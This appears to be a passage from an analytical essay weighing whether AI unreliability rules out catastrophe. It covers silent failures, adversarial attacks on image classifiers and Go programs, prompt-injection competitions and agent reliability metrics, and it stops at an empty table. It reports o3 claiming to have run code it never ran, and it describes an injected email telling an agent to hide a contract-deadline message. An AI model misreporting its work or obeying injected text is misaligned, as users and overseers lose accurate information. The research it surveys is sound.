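Ten years after Sculley's paper, Murphy and Underwood, two engineers with long experience of running large systems, found that the problem had grown. Their 2025 ACM Queue article, *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, explains why the usual monitoring methods break down. An engineer checks an ordinary web service by sending it a standard request and comparing the reply with the expected one. Suppose an engineer tests a language model this way by asking how many legs humans have, with "two" as the expected answer. A better model may reply that most people have two but some have one or none, and the automatic check will mark this as a failure. Checking each answer properly as it comes out would take about as much computing as producing it.

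Another standard method is to give a new version to a small share of users and watch what happens. Murphy and Underwood note that this takes a long time with a model, because its behaviour depends on what users are doing, and several models running at once can affect one another. The only test known to work is how real users react, so companies in effect rely on their customers for quality control. Those reactions can also be misleading. OpenAI once released a version of its chatbot that flattered people excessively, partly because users had responded well to that behaviour in the short term.

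Murphy and Underwood also cite a 2024 survey in which half of machine learning practitioners did not monitor how their models performed in production. They write that this would be clear professional negligence in ordinary software.

### A month of lower quality at Anthropic

Anthropic monitors its models and has strong commercial reasons to, but in 2025 it missed a silent failure for weeks. A bug degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August until the company fixed it on 4 September, according to dates quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Two more bugs appeared in late August. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and a third made the system choose lower-quality output more often than it should have.

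Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and these bugs were in the software that distributes requests and turns the model's probabilities into text, not in the model itself. Users complained that Claude had got worse, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the drop at first looked like normal variation. A language model gives different answers to the same question even when nothing is broken, so a small fall in average quality is hard to distinguish from chance.

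Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the routing bug initially affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The company's tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. That recovery also meant that an occasional bad step did not always ruin the task.

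### Agents that report work they did not do

Agents create another kind of silent failure because they write their own progress reports. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce found that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running it. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number. The model gave a number and described a program it claimed to have used to check it. The number was not prime, and when the user objected, the model blamed a copying error.

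OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a test of the same tendency, in which OpenAI removed the charts from a benchmark of questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI judged 4.8% of o3's responses deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI was testing its own products, and both models are now old, but these declines are consistent with the fall in hallucination on factual tests.

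The scoring argument from Kalai and colleagues applies here too. If a grader reads only an agent's final message, an agent that failed can earn a point by claiming it finished but not by admitting it failed. Some newer tests remove that reward by inspecting the work instead. Artificial Analysis grades one set of office tasks by the final state of the databases the agent was supposed to change. In its legal test, a document gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even when it meets every other requirement. A customer who delegates a task to save time will usually check the work far less thoroughly.

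A system that falsely reports success may still have the information that it failed. For example, an agent may receive an error message but tell its user that everything went well. The user is then unaware of the failure, but the agent has what it needs to try again.

### Unnoticed errors in a long plan

Engineers naturally conclude from these failures that a system unaware of its errors can't carry out a long plan. Suppose an AI invents a fact at the third step of a plan and relies on it at the twelfth. If nothing reveals the mistake, all the work built on it is wasted, and a takeover would presumably take far more than twelve steps.

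The inference depends on how unaware the systems are. Current models have some ability to recognise what they don't know. They guess less when a question states a penalty for wrong answers, and conflicting answers from the same model are a useful warning that it may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier research that found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is right. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate suggests that training can make good use of this ability, at least for short factual questions. An agent may find it harder to judge whether a long piece of its own work is sound.

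Hallucination also matters much less when outside feedback quickly exposes errors, as when code fails to run or a proof checker rejects a faulty proof. But some parts of a takeover, such as judging whether officials have become suspicious, would provide only slow, ambiguous feedback, so an invented fact could go uncorrected until it was too late.

Critics of the engineers' argument reply that undetected errors also make a system dangerous to rely on. People tend to repair or switch off a system when its failures are obvious, as Michigan's hospital did when it paused its sepsis alerts. A system whose errors go unnoticed stays in use, and other people and programs come to depend on it. If thousands of organisations use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

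This reply concerns accidents rather than a deliberate takeover, and an accident could still cause mass deaths. But the silent failures described here led to bad code, missed diagnoses and wrong voting information. A faulty system could kill on a far larger scale only if it controlled something lethal and nobody independently checked its output.

Silent failures are also evidence about how well developers monitor their systems. Many accounts of how humanity would stop a dangerous AI assume that somebody would notice it in time. Anthropic took about a month to find and fix a bug that its customers were complaining about, and an AI that hid its behavior could be harder to detect.

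## Failure under deliberate attack

The failures described so far were accidental. Someone who wants a model to fail can search for an adversarial input, which is an input chosen to make the model fail. Such inputs exist even for models that rarely fail by accident.

An ordinary error rate is an average over the situations that come up naturally. An attacker replaces each situation with the worst version of it that he can produce. In the notation used above for distribution shift, the expected error becomes:

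R_attack(P) = Σ P(x, y) × max_t ℓ(f(t(x)), y)

Here t is any change the attacker can make without changing the right answer. If almost every input has a nearby version that the model gets wrong, the model can have a very low R(P) and still fail nearly every time under attack.

### Tiny changes to an image

Image classifiers can fail when someone deliberately makes small changes to an image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly see the changes.

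Random changes reduced accuracy far less than targeted ones. When the team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Targeted changes less than a tenth as large reduced it to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that starts from the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε, an amount too small to notice. He raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the output in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output changes by:

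ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, each input moves the output by only 0.00007 on average, but together they move it by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical total grows with √n instead of n. Here that total is about 0.03 if the weights are all of similar size.

Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that designers keep neural networks close to linear, though not fully linear, because this makes them easier to train. They altered images of digits using an attack that treated the network as linear around each image. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the network was still 81% confident, on average, in its remaining errors.

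The linear account is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are considerably less linear in the direction of such an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the account's main assumption. The linear account still explains why thousands of invisible changes can have a large combined effect.

### A bad Go player that beats a superhuman one

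These classifiers may have been fragile because they weren't good enough at their task. We can test that idea with the board game Go, because the best programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's had. KataGo gets stronger with more "visits", roughly the number of possible continuations it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

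The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, and sometimes until the move before. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He then won, without computer help, more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found this weakness.

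KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two of their own by training new attackers against each repaired program. The table gives the results when each repaired program made 65,536 visits per move.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on positions from the attack, up to May 2024 | 56% |
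| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then retraining the program to resist it | 42% |
| A Go program built on a different type of neural network | 78% |

The first repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but most of the effective new attacks were variants of the same ring trick. The programs seem to have learned to recognise only the shapes that appeared in training, whereas a person who understands the trick can defend against all the variants. Another new attacker used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It beat a December 2023 version in 91% of games at a lower search setting.

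The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the program from the nine rounds 81% of the time at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against known attacks also took relatively little computing, since finding the attacks in those nine rounds took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

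These experiments weaken the case for inferring low ability from stupid mistakes. KataGo makes an error that a novice could learn to avoid, yet it would still easily beat any professional who played normally. Similar blind spots in a future AI would protect only people who had found them.

### Size and reasoning time

Carlini said in a 2024 talk that researchers studying adversarial attacks "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Language models have since become much larger, and many now reason at length before they answer. Either change might have made them more robust.

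Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Most of the tasks were simple, such as recognising spam. Without special training to resist attacks, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

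Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Attackers can spend more too, however, so Howe and colleagues compared the two sides' costs. Let D be the computing spent on adversarial training and A the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the relationship was roughly:

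A = c × D^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled his resources would gain an advantage. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, very large models would eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. The models in the study are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show whether that point is near.

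Giving models more time to reason has produced more encouraging results. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, without any training against the attacks. On clear-cut tasks, such as doing a sum despite inserted text meant to make the model answer "42", the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero. Extra time helped much less with requests for harmful information. Even human judges often disagreed about which answers to those requests broke the rules, and attackers kept finding wordings that exploited the ambiguity.

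In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. If attackers had access to it, more reasoning made the models easier to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust. So better models can be harder to fool, but developers have to work to make them robust, and high scores on other tasks don't guarantee robustness.

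### Instructions hidden in web pages and documents

Agents give attackers another opportunity because they read material written by strangers. A web page or email can contain text addressed to the agent, and the agent may obey it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. As Anthropic points out, any page, document or advertisement that a browser agent loads could carry an attack.

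*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that tested agents against such attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and with British and American government institutes. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails, and a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

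The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would usually do worse on any single attempt. But successes continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, and even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

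More capable models were not clearly safer. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its vulnerability was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

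Results from 2026 show substantial progress, at least at Anthropic. In February, VentureBeat reported the company's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% worked within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had independently had the same 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have worked within 20 attempts, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others.

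Later in the year, Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These are very good results, but zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% on similar ones. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacks came directly through chat but more when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

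A low rate of successful attacks on a fixed test can also mislead, because real attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that rewrites its attacks until they get past whatever defence it is testing. Filters that look for malicious text are weak against it, because the attacker can adapt to a filter already in place. The strongest defences in that study instead restrict where the details of an action may come from. For instance, a payment system could accept an account number only from the user, never from a web page. The model might still be fooled, but the payment wouldn't go through. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, because users often want it to act on what it has read.

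### Who could use the weakness

Vulnerability to deliberate attack has gone unfixed for longer than most other kinds of unreliability that engineers cite, which supports the premise that failures will persist. But unlike hallucination, this weakness can hinder a hostile AI only if somebody attacks the AI.

People might use adversarial attacks against a hostile AI. The Go experiments show that a much weaker player can beat a much stronger one using only legal moves, which is evidence against assuming that a superhuman AI would win every contest. If a hostile system ran as thousands of copies, one well-chosen input might make them all fail.

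However, Wang and colleagues had a fixed copy of KataGo to practise on, as many practice games as they wanted, and about 2,200 days of processor time, spread over many processors. A company whose model had escaped its control might still have a copy, and could search that copy for a weakness if it had enough time and the escaped model hadn't changed much. Practising on a different system would be much less useful. Without further training, the program that beat KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same trick. In the prompt injection contest, attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Even a successful trick might not work for long, because anyone able to retrain the hostile system, possibly including the system itself, would need few resources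 to train it against a known attack.

Criminals and governments attacking a commercial product are in a far better position, because they can buy access to the same model as everybody else, practise for months, and discard failed attempts. A hijacked agent also keeps its skills, so whoever took it over, possibly another AI, could use it to carry out some of the accurate action that a catastrophe is supposed to need.

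Carlini also worries about attacks on deployed models. The harms in the contest were modest, such as a missed deadline, an opened garage door or a security hole added to a program. Attacks, like silent failures, could cause mass deaths only if agents had unchecked control of something lethal.

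## Whether reliability improves as models become more capable

Some newer models hallucinate less, resist attacks better and learn unfamiliar games, but each study behind those findings measured only one kind of failure. Premise 3 of the engineers' argument is about unreliability in general. The broadest attempt to measure general unreliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Stephan Rabanser, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

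### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton team drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have spent decades making dangerous machines dependable. Engineers there ask whether a system behaves the same way every time, whether it keeps working in bad conditions, whether they can predict its failures, and how much harm those failures do. The team turned these questions into four dimensions of reliability, with twelve measures in total.

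| Dimension | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, when data arrives in a new format and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
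| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Each agent worked on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and the team used 165 of them. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

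Every agent attempted every task five times. Where a model had a randomness setting, the team set it to zero, so any differences between its runs came from hardware and software effects such as rounding. The team then repeated the tasks with typos and abbreviations in the instructions, with faults in about a fifth of the tool calls, and with new field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

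### What improved and what didn't

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster, such as when a coding agent deleted a company's live database. Over 24 months, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose a lot on both.

Calibration and rule-following improved most. Two pages on the project's dashboard, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5*, report airline-task results for a small model from March 2024 and a leading one from April 2026. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 67 percentage points, compared with 11 points for GPT-5.5. Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. GPT-5.5's breaches were only slightly milder,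 with an average severity of 0.6 compared with Haiku's 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

Discrimination, the chance that a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure, improved on only one benchmark. On the airline tasks, it rose from 41% for Haiku to 72% for GPT-5.5, where guessing would give 50%. On GAIA, it was 73% for Haiku and 76% for GPT-5.5, and some of the most recent models got worse. So newer models estimate how often they fail much more accurately, but on open-ended questions they are hardly better at identifying which answers are wrong, which is what a person needs to know when deciding what to double-check.

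Most models already handled broken tools and reformatted data well, so there was little room for improvement. They still had trouble with reworded requests. On GAIA, one model kept only 66% of its accuracy when the instructions read as if someone had typed them in a hurry.

Run-to-run consistency barely improved. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

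The final version of the paper added several newer models and closed some leaks that had let agents find GAIA's answers, including an answer file in a folder the agents could open. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the new models were clearly more accurate than the old ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the tracker listed no model released after May, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than earlier models on unfamiliar games, is also more consistent.

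### How the consistency score works

The finding about consistency is the one that best supports the engineers, so it matters how the team calculated it. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. A task solved 10% of the time scores 0.64, the same as one solved 90% of the time.

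The team designed its measures so that they would not rise automatically with accuracy, but this makes the consistency scores of weak and strong models hard to compare. If a model goes from solving every task 10% of the time to 90% of the time, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0 at the halfway point and then climbs back to 0.64. Comparing only the first and last scores would therefore show no change.

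Similarly, among the real models on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and the most accurate answers 79.2%, yet both have a consistency score of 0.84. Most of the less accurate model's consistency score comes from getting the same questions wrong every time.

A little algebra recovers something more useful. The expression (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the next one fails. The score therefore measures how often results flip, whichever result is the usual one. If C is the consistency score over five runs, the chance of a success followed by a failure is:

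(5/16) × (1 − C)

The algebra gives a factor of 1/4, and a correction for the small number of runs raises it to 5/16. Subtracting the chance that a first attempt at a task succeeds and a second fails from the accuracy gives pass^2, the chance that both succeed. Dividing pass^2 by the accuracy gives the chance that a success repeats. The table applies this calculation to the figures on Princeton's dashboard, including those for GPT-5.2.

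| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Consistency score | Pass^2 | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 13% | 64% |
| τ-bench airline | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 54% | 89% |
| τ-bench airline | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 74% | 93% |
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 8% | 61% |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% | 80% |
| GAIA | Most accurate model | 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% | 94% |

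On the airline tasks, the consistency score rises only from 0.76 to 0.83 across the three models, while the chance that a success repeats rises from 64% to 93%. The contrast is unusually large because Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest average accuracy of the 15 models, but a customer would certainly notice the difference.

Part of the rise comes directly from higher accuracy, since even an agent that succeeded at random would repeat more of its successes if it succeeded more often. The Princeton team therefore has a fair reason to leave this figure out of a measure of reliability. The figure is still relevant to estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because an AI's plan works if its steps work, whether that is due to capability or reliability.

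The same problem affects the finding that larger models are sometimes less consistent. A small model that fails the same questions every time gets a high consistency score. One model that answered 25.7% of GAIA's questions correctly scored 0.82 for consistency, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.5.

Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids the problem, and one such comparison is good evidence for the team's view. It shows that two models can be nearly equal in capability but differ greatly in reliability. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the GAIA questions correctly and another model in the study answered 68.5%, but their consistency scores were 0.60 and 0.84. GPT-5.5 followed a success with a failure in about 12.5% of pairs of attempts, and the other model did so in about 5%.

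The overall reliability score also includes measures that have little to do with whether an agent succeeds. An agent loses points if it takes its actions in a different order each time or if its costs vary, which matters to auditors and accounts departments. But an AI that reached its goal by a different route on each attempt would be no less dangerous, and might be harder to anticipate. The team accepts that varied routes can be an advantage in some work and suggests leaving out the measure of action order in those cases.

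### Succeeding every time

Pass^k is easier to interpret, because an agent gets no credit for failing consistently. When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024, the best agents they tested completed fewer than half of its tasks on a single run and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight runs.

The Princeton dashboard doesn't give pass^5, the share of tasks solved on all five runs, for the airline tasks, but its other figures limit what it could be. Claude 3 Haiku's was at most about 13%, since that was its pass^2. GPT-5.5's was at least about 58%, which assumes that it got every task with mixed results right on four of the five runs. On this fixed set of tasks, then, dependable success went from rare to fairly common in about two years.

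Newer benchmarks with more realistic work give lower figures, such as the 21% for succeeding in all four attempts at a banking task. Nathan Witkin's collection in Arachne also includes CAR-bench, a test of voice assistants for cars. In some of its 254 tasks, the user requests something the car can't do and the assistant has to say so, while in others the request is ambiguous and the assistant has to ask a question. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for succeeding in all three attempts at a task, 58%.

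The TaxBench result, 78% on one attempt and 29% on all five, needs more caution than it got earlier. The 29% equals 0.78⁵ to the nearest percent, so somebody may have calculated it from the 78% instead of counting the questions the model got right all five times. If so, it is no evidence of whether the model fails on the same questions each time. All of these figures date from mid-2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

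Witkin also infers that reliability grows more slowly than capability, because over the previous year newer models gained much less on the banking tasks and on a test of factual accuracy than on a general index of AI ability. But his graphs plot success on a single attempt for the banking tasks and the factual test, so they show that capability is improving more slowly at some hard and realistic work. A model could make slow progress on banking tasks and still be perfectly consistent at the ones it can do.

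### Whether enough capability would bring reliability

The idea that more capable models might be less reliable predates today's agents. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared earlier and later models from several families. The later models answered more questions correctly, but they also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. They still made errors on easy questions. Those models are now very old, and Gemini 4 Carbon tends to decline questions it can't answer, which shows that developers can reverse at least the decline in avoidance.

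A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence is always 100%. One could therefore object that reliability needs no separate study because it will follow from enough capability. Narayanan and colleagues accept the point about a perfect model but call it "practically vacuous". They expect agents to stay far from perfect for the foreseeable future, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models with the same accuracy can also fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, a company can find those tasks and give them to a person, but if it fails on a different tenth each day, someone has to check everything.

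That is a convincing answer for a company choosing an agent. It also helps explain why coding assistants became popular long before anyone could let them work unsupervised, since programmers review their suggestions before using them.

The answer gives much less support to the argument about catastrophe, because harder benchmarks keep the measured success rate well below 100% by changing the tasks. An agent could become almost perfectly reliable at everything in the 2024 version of τ-bench and still look unreliable in 2028, because researchers would by then be testing it on much harder tasks. A takeover would require a particular set of abilities, which don't become harder to master when benchmarks get harder. Premise 3 holds only if AI systems stay unreliable at those abilities, and a permanent supply of difficult new tests is no evidence that they will.

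### How much work each nine takes

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, said in 2025 that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration that works 90% of the time can therefore still need a lot more work before it becomes a product.

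In *New Paper*, a post about an early version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same pattern. They think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs between three and five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. One reason they give for why they might be wrong is that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years, although they don't believe it will.

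The rule about nines is less comforting than it first sounds. If each nine costs the same amount of work, W, then after a total amount of work E the failure rate is:

10^(−E/W)

Under Karpathy's rule, steady effort makes failures ten times rarer, adding one nine of reliability, in every period of the same length. If each nine took two years, for example, a system that is 90% reliable today would reach 99.999% in eight years. At five years per nine, it would take twenty. Both dates fall within the coming decades, and progress would be faster if companies kept spending more on the work each year. Someone who accepts the rule therefore has a good reason to expect delay. To conclude that the failures will last for decades, they would also have to show that each nine takes very long or that later nines take more work than earlier ones.

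On many realistic jobs, agents haven't yet reached 90% reliability, the first nine. Witkin points out that no model in his collection of benchmarks comes close to 90%, even on a single attempt. The rule doesn't cover how long it takes to get from 37% to 90% on banking tasks.

Having one AI check another, as one of Witkin's readers proposed, can add an extra nine of reliability, but only if their errors are independent. For example, if an agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks, and a checker misses 10% of those mistakes, only 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. However, Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. Checkers built on different models would probably help more.

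The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI companies may have only just begun to train for reliability. The uneven results fit this explanation. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, and the Princeton team suspects that developers have deliberately worked on them. Consistency and discrimination improved little, and the team thinks that either they are harder to improve or developers haven't focused on them yet. The team can't tell which, because the companies keep their training methods secret.

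Ordinary training might neglect consistency. If a developer rewards an agent for its average success rate, raising the rate on one task from 30% to 40% is worth as much as raising it from 90% to 100%. If the reward is pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts, the first improvement adds about 0.0006 to the score and the second adds 0.57. This reward would concentrate training on tasks that the agent already completes almost every time. It would also reward the agent little for attempting anything new, so a developer would probably want to switch to it late in training or mix the two rewards.

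The GAIA comparison is some evidence that developers can influence consistency. GPT-5.5 and its more consistent rival answered the same questions with the same supporting software, so the difference presumably comes from the models and how their developers trained and run them. Still, GPT-5.5 was one of the newest models in the study and came from one of the richest companies in the field, so either OpenAI did not prioritize this kind of consistency or it tried and found it hard to achieve.

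## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds dependable, but a long task has many steps. In lectures in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this into an argument against language models. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of getting through n steps is:

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun applied the formula to the word fragments a model writes in sequence, and concluded that long answers would almost certainly go wrong. Engineers more often apply it to an agent's actions, where it seems to rule out a takeover. Even with an error rate of one in 100,000, the chance of success over a million steps would be 0.005%.

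The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that nobody corrects them. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and code during a task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies only about seven errors per million tokens. More plausibly, agents make errors much more often and correct most of them.

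### The half-life of an agent

The best data on how success falls with task length come from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against human completion time, and used it to estimate the agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a horizon of 59 minutes. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was 15 minutes.

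Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that a very simple model could explain these curves. In radioactive decay, an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail in the same way, with a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length t is then:

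S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here T is the 50% horizon, which works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close to the predicted third given how noisy the data were.

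This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of word fragments. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their chance of failing had stayed constant from minute to minute, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

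Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with length:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The leading ones were between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at about 0.37. Better models had lower hazards overall, but their shape was no closer to the human one. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard.

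The choice of curve matters a lot for very short and very long tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. The table shows what three curves through that point would imply. METR fits log-logistic curves, and the one in the table has the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve.

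| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
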